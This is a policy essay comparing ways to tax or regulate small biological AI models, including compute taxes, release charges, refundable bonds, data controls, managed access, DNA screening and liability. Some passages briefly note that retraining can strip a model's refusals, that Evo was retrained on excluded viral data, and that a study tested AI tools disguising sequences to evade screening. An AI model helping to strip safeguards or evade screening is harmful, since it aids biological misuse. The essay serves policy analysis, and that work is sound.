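Suppose that two biological models each have an expected outside cost of $6 million. One took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about as much as xTrimoPGLM-100B, and the other took 10²² FLOP. At the hypothetical ordinary rate, the tax would be $600,000 on the large model and $10,000 on the small one. To raise both bills to $6 million, the government would have to multiply the rate by 10 for the large model and by 600 for the small one.

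Both models are biological, so a domain rate applies the same multiplier to each. A multiplier of 10 would set the tax on the small model at $100,000, a sixtieth of what it should be, while a multiplier of 600 would set the tax on the large model at $360 million, sixty times too much. A multiplier of about 20 would raise the right total, $12 million, but nearly all of it would come from the large model.

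Real tools are even further apart. AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, took 1.38 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Rivera. RFDiffusion, which designs entirely new proteins, took 2.14 × 10²⁰. He thinks that designing new proteins may have more potential for harm than predicting the structures of proteins, yet the Biden order's threshold would have caught AlphaFold 3 and missed RFDiffusion. The table shows what would happen to models of these sizes if every one of them had the same expected outside cost of $6 million. (The cost is invented, and is not an estimate for any real tool.)

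| Model of the same size as | Training compute (FLOP) | Ordinary tax | Multiplier needed for $6 million | Tax at a multiplier of 10 | Tax at a multiplier of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ | $600,000 | 10 | $6 million | $360 million |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.38 × 10²³ | $138,000 | about 43 | $1.4 million | $83 million |
| Hypothetical small model | 10²² | $10,000 | 600 | $100,000 | $6 million |
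| RFDiffusion | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | $214 | about 28,000 | $2,140 | $128,400 |

In general, a model with expected outside cost H needs a multiplier of H ÷ (t × C), so halving the compute doubles the multiplier. If the government wrote that formula into the law, the tax would be t × C × H ÷ (t × C), which equals H. Compute would cancel out, and every model in the category would owe the same amount.

It is somewhat unfair to assume that the large and small models are equally dangerous, because larger biological models are usually more capable. But a single multiplier would suit both only if the large model, which uses sixty times the compute, also had sixty times the expected harm. If expected harm instead doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and the small model's expected cost is $6 million, the large model's is about $21 million. The small model would then need a multiplier of 600, and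 the large model one of about 34.

For some tasks, even that relationship may be overstated. Rivera points to ProteinGym, a public set of tests for protein models. In its tests on the effects of mutations, GEMME, a lightweight model with a few simple parameters, ranked tenth out of 72, ahead of several larger and more complex models.

### A flat charge per model

If compute is a poor guide to harm within a hazard band, it makes sense to charge a fixed amount for each model in the band. If compute is somewhat informative, the government could add a small amount per FLOP. In the earlier example, a flat charge of $6 million would be right for both models. A flat charge would also make it worthwhile to tax models as small as RFDiffusion, which no plausible multiplier would do.

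Under a flat charge, though, developers no longer save tax by using less compute. They can save only by not building the model, changing it enough to reach a lower band, or making fewer models. A laboratory might make fewer models by combining several narrow tools into one broad one, which could be more dangerous than the separate tools.

The law would also have to define what counts as one model, which is hard because developers often train several versions. Sammet and Wale faced a related problem with their data tax, because someone could change a single parameter in a trained network and call the result new. They propose counting a model as new only if it was trained from scratch. Under a flat charge, that definition would exempt every fine-tuned copy, including one like the version of Evo trained on viruses.

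The size of the charge is another difficulty. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the compute for a 10²² FLOP model costs about $100,000, so a $6 million charge would be sixty times that. Rivera says that academics commonly develop these tools and often can't afford even the servers needed to control who uses them. Most academic groups would give up on the model, so the charge would act more like a ban than a tax.

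A commenter on the forum post argues that the first company to reach a new level of capability creates most of the extra risk, while companies that later build similar or weaker models add less. This objection applies to flat charges as well. It seems right for biological tools, especially when the first one is freely available. According to Zakaria, over 60% of the tools in RAND's top band are open source. A new tool that duplicates one of these gives a malicious user little that he couldn't already download, so charging its developer the full $6 million would be far too much. To charge the right amount, the government would have to work out what each new model adds to the tools already available, and revise its bands whenever a developer published another one.

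## The case for charging developers who release open weights

A charge on each new model works poorly for altered copies. Thousands of people would owe it if every fine-tuned copy counted as a new model, but if no copy counted, someone who retrained a model on dangerous data would owe nothing. A government could instead charge the developer who published the original weights, who would pay at release for harm that other people might later do with the model.

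### Why charge at release

Publishing a model's weights makes it far cheaper to build similar models. Suppose a base model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and someone can teach it a new skill with another 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price of about 70 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the original training cost $1.4 million and the extra training costs $350. Without the published weights, anyone who wanted the finished model would have to pay both amounts. Under an ordinary training-compute tax, however, the developer owes the same whether it publishes the weights or keeps them private.

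A release is also permanent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models list recalling a model from the market among the measures the Commission can request. The developer of an open model could respond to such a request by deleting its download page, but everyone who had already copied the weights would keep them. A charge has to come at or before the release to influence the developer's decision.

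Developers who release open weights are usually easy to find, since most want people to use their model and credit them for it. Thousands of people may modify a popular model, and they can do so privately. Faivre and Cen say that governments choosing whom to tax in the AI supply chain should consider who ought to bear the burden, whom they can feasibly tax, and whether the tax gives that party the right incentives. Taxing the developers who release weights looks feasible, but it is more doubtful that the tax would give them the right incentives.

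Governments collect fuel duty from a small number of fuel companies instead of millions of drivers, and the companies pass it on in the price, so people who drive more pay more. Open weights are normally free, so a developer charged for releasing them has no price to raise and can't pass the charge on to the people who modify the model. The charge can still make releases rarer or safer.

### Taxing a model's whole ancestry

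One way to make modifiers pay is to tax each derivative on all the compute behind it, including compute that other people used. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, defines a model's training compute this way in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. He adds up the compute in what he calls the compute causal graph, which contains every computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different.

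The compute count for a fine-tuned model includes the base model's training compute and the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing the new data. For a distilled model, which is a small model that learns from the output of a larger "teacher", the count includes the teacher's training compute. The count continues back through earlier generations and stops where a person has significantly changed the input. It excludes trial models that people reject.

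The table applies the invented rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP to the base model above, to copies of it, and to a small model distilled from a frontier model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Compute its maker used (FLOP) | Tax on that compute alone | Tax on lineage compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 × 10²⁴ | $2 million | $2 million |
| One fine-tuned copy | 5 × 10²⁰ | $500 | about $2 million |
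| 1,000 fine-tuned copies | 5 × 10²³ in total | $500,000 | about $2 billion |
| Small distilled model | 10²² | $10,000 | about $500 million |

Lineage compute probably better indicates what a derivative can do, because a fine-tuned copy inherits most of its abilities. But it is a bad tax base. If all 1,000 copies are harmless, their makers owe about $2 billion for a training run that cost $1.4 million. If one copy is dangerous and has an expected cost to others of $6 million (an invented figure), its maker pays a third of what he should, while the makers of the 999 harmless copies together pay almost $2 billion.

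Aguirre wants to cap training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, not tax it. Under a cap, counting the same base model a thousand times does no harm, because each copy is either over the limit or under it. His scheme would also impose no requirements during training on narrow systems that are strong in only one respect, such as AlphaFold, which he classes as strong in intelligence but not in generality.

A tax credit would remove the double counting, as it does in value-added taxes, where a business subtracts the tax its suppliers have already paid. If the base model's developer had paid $2 million, each modifier would subtract that amount and owe $500. The modifier would owe the same $500 on the fine-tuning alone, so the lineage calculation only matters when nobody has paid tax on the base model.

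Modifiers would also struggle to work out what they owed, because developers often don't publish their training compute. Aguirre's definition, read literally, could make anyone who trains on web text add the compute of every chatbot that wrote some of it, and a great deal of web text now comes from chatbots.

### How existing laws count derivatives

Lawmakers have faced the same question about duties to test and report. The European Commission says that someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally takes on a "provider's" legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the base model in the example, a third is about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 1,300 times what the fine-tuning used. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose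 systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

The Commission expects that few modifications currently pass this test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high bar as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation. Even a modifier who passes it mostly has to document only the changes. (The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means.)

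A different rule applies when a developer works out whether its own model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk. It must include the compute behind any existing weights it merged or built on, as Aguirre would, but need not include the compute that trained a distillation teacher. It must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the compute behind public synthetic data, because developers may not be able to tell such data from other public material. This rule is more workable than Aguirre's definition, but under it the tax on the small distilled model in the table would be not much above $10,000.

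The guidelines also allow a 30% error in compute estimates. An error that size rarely matters when a model is far from a threshold, but it would change a $2 million tax bill by $600,000.

American state laws set a much higher threshold. California's *SB 53* (2025) covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This clearly covers a company that keeps improving its own model. It is less clear whether a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model becomes a "frontier developer", because that definition depends on how much computing power the firm itself has used or intends to use.

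An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came closer to the reasoning behind a release charge. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53 and says the legislature passed it in 2024 but the governor vetoed it. The final text treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Any other fine-tuned version was a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it, too, did not cause or enable critical harm.

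Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, that buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The small distilled model, at $7,000, would have fallen far below the threshold. Lawmakers then dropped the clause. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) received in January, uses California's definition instead, and the governor signed the amendments in March.

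The amended act takes effect in January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it will require large frontier developers to contribute to the regulator's running costs. Developers must pay if they have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million, whether or not they publish their weights.

These laws would do little about the example. The base model was trained with a fiftieth of the compute that the American definitions require. In Europe it would count as a general-purpose model if it could generate text, but not as one with systemic risk, and a free open-source licence would exempt its developer from most of the paperwork. The person who spent $350 on fine-tuning would have no duties under any of these laws.

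### A single payment

A one-time release charge would avoid taxing the same training run repeatedly. The right amount is the expected outside cost of everything people will do with the weights. If 1,000 people modify the base model and one of the results has an expected outside cost of $6 million, the developer who released the base model should pay $6 million. Collecting the same sum from the people who modified it would mean finding all 1,000 and charging each $6,000, even though 999 did nothing dangerous.

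The law could borrow a definition of release from the European Commission. The Commission says that a developer places a general-purpose model on the market when it first uploads the model to a public repository for download, and that the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider. A tax law would also need to cover leaks. Otherwise, a developer could avoid millions in charges by failing to protect its weights.

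As with a charge on new models, a fixed sum for each hazard band would suit small specialised models better than a multiple of their training compute. But the developer would pay the same amount however carefully it prepared the release, and could save money only by not publishing the weights.

### A refundable bond

Under a bond system, the developer would deposit money before release and get it back after some years if nobody had used the model to cause serious harm. American law similarly requires surface coal mining companies to post a bond before they dig, which they recover after restoring the land.

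Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $600 million of harm, an expected outside cost of $6 million. With a $20 million bond and a 50% chance that investigators trace the harm to that model, the developer expects to lose 1% × 50% × $20 million, or $100,000, which is a sixtieth of the expected outside cost. To give the right incentive through forfeiture alone, the bond would have to be $1.2 billion.

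The deposit is expensive even when the model is harmless. At 5% interest, tying up $20 million for five years costs about $5.5 million. The government could pay interest on the deposit, but a university laboratory that doesn't have $20 million still couldn't publish its model.

It is also hard to say when the bond should end. A mining company's bond can end once an inspector confirms that the company has replanted the hillside, but weights never wear out, and they may become more dangerous as people learn better ways to modify them. A bond that the developer forfeits after harm is close to legal liability, and someone would still have to prove which model caused the harm.

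### A discount for safeguards that last

The developer could instead pay less if it made the model safer before release. If the full charge is $6 million and tests suggest that a safeguard removes 80% of the expected harm, the charge falls to $1.2 million. The developer then has a reason to spend up to $4.8 million on the safeguard, and the model still reaches the public.

The tests would have to include attempts to undo the safeguard. A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests may stop refusing after a little further training, and somebody retrained the genomic model Evo on the viruses that its developers had left out of its training data. A tester could get a fixed budget, such as 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a month of work, to try to restore the dangerous ability. A safeguard that can be undone with $350 of compute would earn the developer little or no discount.

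Licence terms alone should not reduce a developer's charge, because a criminal will ignore them. Checks on who downloads the weights might justify a small reduction, although one verified user can pass the weights on to everyone else. The European Commission accepts that a model can still count as open-source if its developer verifies users without discriminating unfairly.

A discount would reward precautions more than European law does. The Commission says that safeguards are not a reason to exempt a powerful model from the systemic-risk category, though they help its provider meet the resulting duties. That approach suits a rule about which models deserve scrutiny, but a corrective charge should reflect the harm that remains after the developer has taken precautions.

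This is the best of the three kinds of release charge because the developer can reduce the bill by doing something useful. But it requires the most work from the government, which would need qualified testers, and the tests could produce dangerous models.

### What open release gives to other people

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) argues broadly for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that most people with access to a powerful model will use it to create and protect, and that society is safer if specialists in cybersecurity and biological weapons everywhere can study the full model. He points out that open-source software runs most of the web. Restricting access, he says, leaves the most powerful technology with a few companies and whoever steals it.

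He also argues that governments should regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, whose maker can't rule out misuse. The law doesn't normally punish the maker of such a tool for what a customer does with it.

Howard was criticizing proposals to license AI development. A charge is milder, since anyone who pays can still publish. But his worry about concentrated power still partly applies. A large company could afford $6 million, while a university group probably couldn't. A company could also avoid the charge by keeping its weights private and selling access to the model, which is the outcome he fears. His point about toolmakers is a weaker objection to a corrective tax, which doesn't require the taxpayer to have done anything wrong.

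The benefits of openness are a deeper problem for the case for a charge. A company that sells access to a model collects part of the model's value from its customers, but a developer who gives the model away collects almost none, so nearly all the value goes to outsiders. A corrective charge should equal the expected harm to outsiders minus the expected benefit to them. If a release is expected to cause outsiders $6 million of harm and bring them $10 million of benefit, the government should pay the developer $4 million.

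The EU's AI Act already imposes lighter duties on open-source models, on the grounds that they contribute to research, innovation and growth and offer transparency. Models with systemic risk do not get this relief.

Supporters of a charge can answer that a model's harms and benefits often come from different parts of it. The filtered version of ESM3 kept most of its general performance but was much worse at predicting viral fitness. A developer charged for a dangerous ability could remove it and still give the public most of the model's benefits. Removal works less well for models that find software flaws, because attackers and defenders want the same skill.

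Howard relies mainly on the history of software and doesn't estimate what open models are worth. No one has a reliable dollar figure for their harm either. For an ordinary open model, it is therefore unclear whether the government should charge the developer or subsidize the release. This is a good reason not to tax every release, but a charge could still be justified for models with a specific, well-documented danger.

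### Counting only the added risk

Even for those models, some of the harm might happen anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with existing technology. They found that existing research was insufficient to measure marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

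A corrective tax should charge developers for the expected harm that a release adds. If malicious users of a new model are expected to cause $6 million in harm to others, but would have caused $5.4 million of it with older tools, the correct charge is the remaining $600,000.

It is hard to decide what counts as an older tool. Suppose ten open models are equally useful to an attacker and together create an expected outside cost of $6 million. Withdrawing any one of them would not reduce that cost, so each developer could truthfully say that its model adds no risk. All ten would pay nothing, although the public would be $6 million better off without them. The government could instead charge the full amount to the first developer to release such a model and nothing to the others. Every developer would then have a reason to let a competitor go first, which might at least delay the danger.

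California's SB 53 contains a version of the added-risk principle under which one model's release can't excuse the next. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an existing source, but not another AI model. New York's amending bill has the same exclusion. A tax based on this rule would charge as much for the second of two identical models as for the first. That is too much for the second, but it is easier to administer than a new comparison after every release.

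### Misuse that nobody can foresee

A developer that releases open weights can't know which of its thousands of users will do something terrible. The Commission similarly concedes that the original developer of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how modifications using more than a third of the original compute will change the risk, which is one reason for giving the modifier its own duties.

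A charge requires an estimate of average harm across many users, so the developer doesn't have to identify the culprit. Motor insurers likewise price policies without knowing who will crash. But insurers have records of millions of accidents, while an official setting a release charge would have very few cases to work from, and perhaps no catastrophic ones. Cheap modifications are easier to anticipate than expensive ones, because the developer can try them before releasing the model. A developer who has spent $1.4 million on a model can afford a few $350 experiments to find out what someone might turn it into.

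### Releases from abroad

A national release charge would miss many foreign models. xTrimoPGLM-100B came from China, and anyone with an internet connection can use weights published there. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may look for the places with the lowest taxes, and uploading a file from another country is much easier than moving a data centre.

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based. But foreign developers of free open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. If a release charge followed the same rules, there might be nobody in the EU to bill for small, high-risk models.

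Foreign competition also reduces the charge that domestic developers should pay. If the tax deters a domestic developer from publishing a model and a foreign one publishes an equivalent the next month, the tax has only delayed the release by a month. If there is a 70% chance of an equivalent foreign release at about the same time, a domestic release with an expected outside cost of $6 million adds only about $1.8 million in expected cost.

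The government could charge domestic websites for hosting untaxed models, but users could download them from a foreign site. It could also revive the lineage tax, with a credit for tax already paid. A domestic company that fine-tuned an untaxed foreign model of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then owe about $2 million, while one that used a taxed domestic model would owe $500. This would protect domestic developers who release open weights from unfair competition and might persuade foreign developers to pay voluntarily. The tax would do little to prevent misuse, because someone planning an attack would download the foreign model and not pay the tax.

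## The case against taxing these models at all

Every charge described so far lets a developer go ahead after paying. Allowing that may be a mistake when a small model could help someone start an epidemic, and a government might do better to control such models directly and tax only the largest training runs. Most of the support for this view comes from writers who were not discussing AI taxes, and some of their arguments apply here better than others.

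### When a limit beats a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of controlling activities such as pollution. A regulator can set a price, such as a tax on each ton, and let firms choose how much to emit, or it can set the amount and let firms meet it as cheaply as they can. If the regulator has full knowledge of everyone's costs, the two methods give the same result, because it can choose a tax that produces whatever amount it wants.

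The methods differ when the regulator is unsure what it costs firms to cut back. A tax then leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, and a limit leaves the cost uncertain. Let b be how fast the harm from one more unit rises as the activity grows, and c how fast the value of one more unit to its producers falls. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about that value. Weitzman's result, rewritten for a harmful activity, gives the expected advantage of the tax over the limit:

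Δ = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

A limit is better than a tax whenever b is larger than c, meaning that the marginal harm curve is steeper than the curve for the marginal cost of cutting back. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that each of several countries can use the same test to choose between the two methods for harms that cross borders, as long as their uncertainties are independent.

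Suppose a regulator wants developers to release 20 biological models each year. At that number, one more release would be worth $12 million to its developer and would cause $12 million of expected harm to others. Each further release raises the marginal harm by $1 million but lowers the marginal value by only $100,000. A tax of $12 million per release produces 20 releases if the regulator has judged the value correctly. If every release is worth $1 million more than the regulator expected, developers release 30, and if it is worth $1 million less, they release 10. On average, the tax leaves society $45 million a year worse off than a limit of 20 would. If each further release instead raised the marginal harm by $100,000 and lowered the marginal value by $1 million, the tax would be better than the limit, but only by $450,000 a year.

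Weitzman noticed this lopsidedness. He thought that prices could be "a disastrous choice of instrument" far more often than limits could.

Dangerous biological models fit Weitzman's theory only partly. He had in mind harm that jumps at some point, such as when pollution makes a river unfit for swimming. With a model that designs contagious viruses, the jump comes at the first open release. After that, marginal harm falls, because a tenth equivalent model adds little to the other nine, whereas Weitzman assumed in his formula that marginal harm keeps rising. He warned that without the usual assumptions about the shape of the curves, there may be no price that produces the amount the regulator wants. His preference for limits still makes sense if the right number of releases is zero. A rule can set that number directly, but a tax achieves it only if it exceeds what the keenest developer would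 pay, which makes it effectively a ban.

He also pointed out that a price works less well than a standard when officials can't measure an activity on a continuous scale but can easily check whether someone has met the standard. His example was open-pit mining, where nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Biological models are similar, because the harm a model adds is very hard to measure, but officials can fairly easily check whether its developer has published the weights.

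Weitzman also provides the best reply, which is that a tax does better when there are many independent producers, because their individual surprises partly cancel out and those who gain most from the activity do more of it. If n developers in the example have unrelated surprises, the tax's advantage in millions of dollars is 5 − 50/n, which is positive once there are more than ten of them. But this advantage depends on the surprises being nearly unrelated. With 40 developers, a correlation of about 8% between them makes the limit better again. The correlation is probably higher than that, because a new training method or a big grant programme would make releases more valuable to all developers at once. A tax therefore looks most suitable for ordinary biological tools, whose harm is modest and doesn't rise suddenly, but a government has the least reason to tax these tools.

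### Attackers won't care about the bill

A tax will not stop someone who wants to kill thousands of people. At the hypothetical rate, the person who fine-tuned an open model for $350 would owe another $500. That is little compared with the laboratory equipment and months of work an attacker would still need, and an attacker would be unlikely to file a tax return. Much larger sums would not stop every attacker either. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had enough money to build its own chemical weapons plant.

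This is correct, but a tax on developers can be useful even if it doesn't deter attackers. An attacker's capabilities depend on what other people have built and published, and those people are mostly scientists with budgets. A university group facing a large tax might leave dangerous viral data out of its model's training set, as ESM3-open's developers did without a tax, or keep the weights on its own server.

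A tax's effect on developers depends on its size. The ordinary tax on a model of 10²² FLOP is $10,000, much less than a year's pay for one researcher, and few groups would redesign a project to save it. A charge of several million dollars would change their plans, but it would have to be a charge on release or on hazardous models, because multiplying the compute tax would not reliably produce one that large. Even a large charge can't affect models that are already public. RAND found that most of the tools in its highest-concern band were open source, so an attacker would still have tools to choose from, whatever taxed developers do from now on.

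### Nobody knows the right rate

Nobody can estimate these models' expected cost to others well enough to set a corrective tax. Suppose experts put the chance that a model causes a catastrophe between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, and the cost of the catastrophe between $10 billion and $10 trillion. The correct tax is then between $1,000 and $1 billion. Faivre and Cen also cite a worry from economics that corrective taxes fail when the state can't account for everything that affects expected harm. For a biological model, those factors include what data people will use to modify it and how good vaccines will be in ten years.

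An official who restricts a model instead of taxing it is still judging that its harm outweighs its value. Weitzman argued that finding the right amount is neither easier nor harder than finding the right price, since both require the same information. Uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in his formula because it hurts a tax and a limit equally. The limit gains an advantage, however, if harm tends to be high when the cost of cutting back is also high.

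If keeping a model's weights private would cost the developer and its users $2 million, and the expected harm from publishing them is between $50 million and $5 billion, restricting the weights is right. A tax on publishing set anywhere in that range would also work, because the developer would keep the weights private to avoid paying it. If the range instead runs from $1,000 to $1 billion, the restriction and the tax could both be mistakes, because the harm might be less than $2 million.

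A tax requires a figure that officials can defend in court against a taxpayer who asks why it is $6 million instead of $4 million. Officials can avoid most of this dispute by requiring cheap precautions instead. If a safeguard costs $20,000, they only have to be confident that it prevents more than $20,000 of expected harm.

Faivre and Cen suggest that a government unsure of the harm could deliberately set the tax too low, which would limit the damage from overestimating it and still raise money. But a low tax on small models might be worse than no tax.

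### When a fee reads as permission

The best-known evidence that a small fine can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks in 1998, then introduced a fine in six of the centres, chosen at random. Parents who were at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, on top of a monthly fee of about $380.

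In the six centres, late arrivals rose from an average of 8 per centre per week before the fine to about 16 during the twelve weeks after it began. Lateness stayed high after the researchers abolished the fine, averaging almost 19 a week over the last four weeks. In the four centres that never had a fine, it fell from 10 a week to about 8.

The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late, so they had some reason to fear a serious response, such as losing their place. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine led parents to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and that they still believed this after the fine was removed.

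Developers of biological models are in a somewhat similar position. The rules about what they may publish are vague, and some hold back out of caution or concern for their reputation. A tax of $10,000 could persuade them that the government has considered the matter and doesn't mind them publishing if they pay. Faivre and Cen are also concerned that firms may treat a tax as a "moral license".

The evidence for this effect is mixed. In later online surveys about the day-care situation, respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. Surveys are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, but the original experiment included only six centres with a fine. Larger penalties do seem to deter people. In Finland, where speeding fines rise with income, fines averaging €200 more cut reoffending by 15% over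 the next six months, mostly among high earners facing the highest fines. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought it likely that no parent would come late if the fine were very large.

To correct the belief that caused the trouble in Haifa, a government could also state in law that paying the tax doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits or from an order to withdraw a model. This wouldn't help with developers who simply feel less guilty after paying. But the danger is greatest when the charge is small and no other legal constraint applies, as would be the case for a small biological model under a flat compute tax.

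### Keeping dangerous data out of training

Instead of taxing these models, a government could regulate the training data, access to the finished tool, or DNA purchases, or it could hold developers liable for harm.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and Berke, 2026) proposes sorting data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, by analogy with the safety levels of biological laboratories. The level depends on how much a type of data would be expected to contribute to a dangerous ability if someone trained a model on it. Each level has its own technical restrictions, and the proposal includes a way to govern new data as scientists produce it. The paper favours data controls partly because computing power and programming skill are now so widely available. A developer can easily get 10²² FLOP but would struggle to repeat years of experiments on which mutations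 make a virus spread.

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues ask governments and research funders to restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and to review the restrictions regularly. They think open data has served science well in almost every field. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed a call for such controls after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the proposal to how institutions handle sensitive health records.

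Data controls would reach people who fine-tune existing models, whom a tax on new models would miss. In a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, Jaime Yassif includes fine-tuning data among the data to control. But controls can't recall data that is already public. Viral genomes like those used to retrain Evo have been in open databases for years, so the benefit would come mostly from controlling data from future experiments.

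Restrictions might also slow research when it is most urgent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that otherwise welcomes the proposal, considers how the levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine designers began work within days. Requiring every laboratory to apply for access first could have led to more deaths. The plan to restrict only a narrow set of data reduces this risk, but officials would be tempted to restrict too much data about a new pandemic virus.

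### Letting people use a tool without giving it away

A developer can put a model on a server and let people send it questions without letting them download it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, builds a system around this idea. It divides tools into four risk levels. Developers would publish only the lowest-risk tools in full. Users of the other tools would have to show that they have a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks for riskier tools. The checks could be lighter if a developer offered a tool only through a server instead of handing over the weights, because server access lets the developer monitor use and keep its safeguards in place.

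Some developers already do something similar. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through Google DeepMind's server, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. Such arrangements have partly commercial motives, but their existence at least shows that they are practical.

Carter and Butchello say a developer could also publish the code and training data but withhold the weights, if retraining the model would cost too much for most people. This works for a frontier model but not for a small one, because at Heim and Koessler's price, the compute to train a model the size of RFDiffusion costs about $150. The developer of a small, dangerous tool would have to withhold some of the data as well.

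The framework comes from interviews with tool developers and other experts, followed by a workshop in September 2025, so it reflects informed opinion about what would work and offers no evidence that managed access has prevented an attack. It also works only if developers agree to use it. Academic scientists get more credit for publishing a tool openly than for guarding it, and someone has to pay for the server for as long as people use the tool. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the rules. Scientists could also avoid a charge for releasing the weights by keeping them on a server, but free hosting would spare them the cost of running it.

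### Checking orders for DNA

A design for a virus is harmless until someone makes the virus. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks apply whether the design came from a taxed model, a foreign one or a textbook. For small models, screening has a great advantage over a tax because the government doesn't have to find the model or know how much compute went into it.

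Screening also has weaknesses. A customer can look for a company that doesn't screen, or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Biological AI tools may also help people get past the checks. Carter and Butchello describe a study in *Science* that tested whether such tools could disguise a dangerous sequence so that screening would miss it. The team decided that some of its data and software could help people evade screening, so Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to share them only with approved users.

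These measures don't help against cyber models, since screening DNA orders doesn't stop cyberattacks. Controls on data and access could in principle cover cyber models, but the ones proposed here concern biology.

### Liability and insurance

The law could instead make developers pay for harm after it happens. A developer who expects to be sued has a reason to take care, and the government doesn't have to estimate each model's risk in advance. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives two reasons to prefer this approach: the people who run a risky activity usually know more about its risks than a regulator does, and courts have to act only when harm occurs.

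He also gave two reasons against it. Someone who can't pay for all the harm he causes has too little reason to prevent it, and so does someone who may never be sued. Both apply to small developers of biological models. Suppose a company with $2 million in assets releases the model from the bond example, which has a 1% chance of causing $600 million of harm and so an expected outside cost of $6 million. The company can't lose more than $2 million, so it expects to lose only $20,000, or $10,000 if investigators have an even chance of tracing the harm to its model. It has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on a safeguard that would remove the risk.

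On this point Shavell's reasoning favours a charge in advance, because the developer pays before anyone knows whether the harm will occur. A $6 million charge, waived for developers who install the safeguard, would make it well worth spending $50,000 on the safeguard. A company that couldn't raise $6 million or make its model safe would have to give up the release. This is probably the best argument for taxing small developers of dangerous models, but it supports a charge based on hazard, not one based on FLOP.

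Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with developers who can't pay damages. The insurer would owe the damages, so it would have to charge the company in the example about $6 million plus its own costs. The premium would in effect be a tax, set by an insurer that would lose its own money if it set the rate too low. The insurer could charge less to developers who filter their data or keep their weights private. But if it couldn't observe these precautions, insured developers would have even less reason to take them.

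Insurers would have as few past cases to work from as an official setting a release charge, and they may refuse to cover catastrophes. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but it also caps their total liability. A similar cap for AI developers would make insurance easier to buy but leave the public to bear any harm above the cap.

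### Bills and budgets

American policy in 2026 is moving more towards direct controls on biological models than towards taxes on them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), an August report from Harvard's Belfer Center, has a fifteen-page appendix on legislative proposals about biosecurity and AI, and a shorter one on liability for the biological risks of AI models. Its chapter on prevention has sections on general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools, and the screening of DNA orders together with laboratory regulation, but none on taxes.

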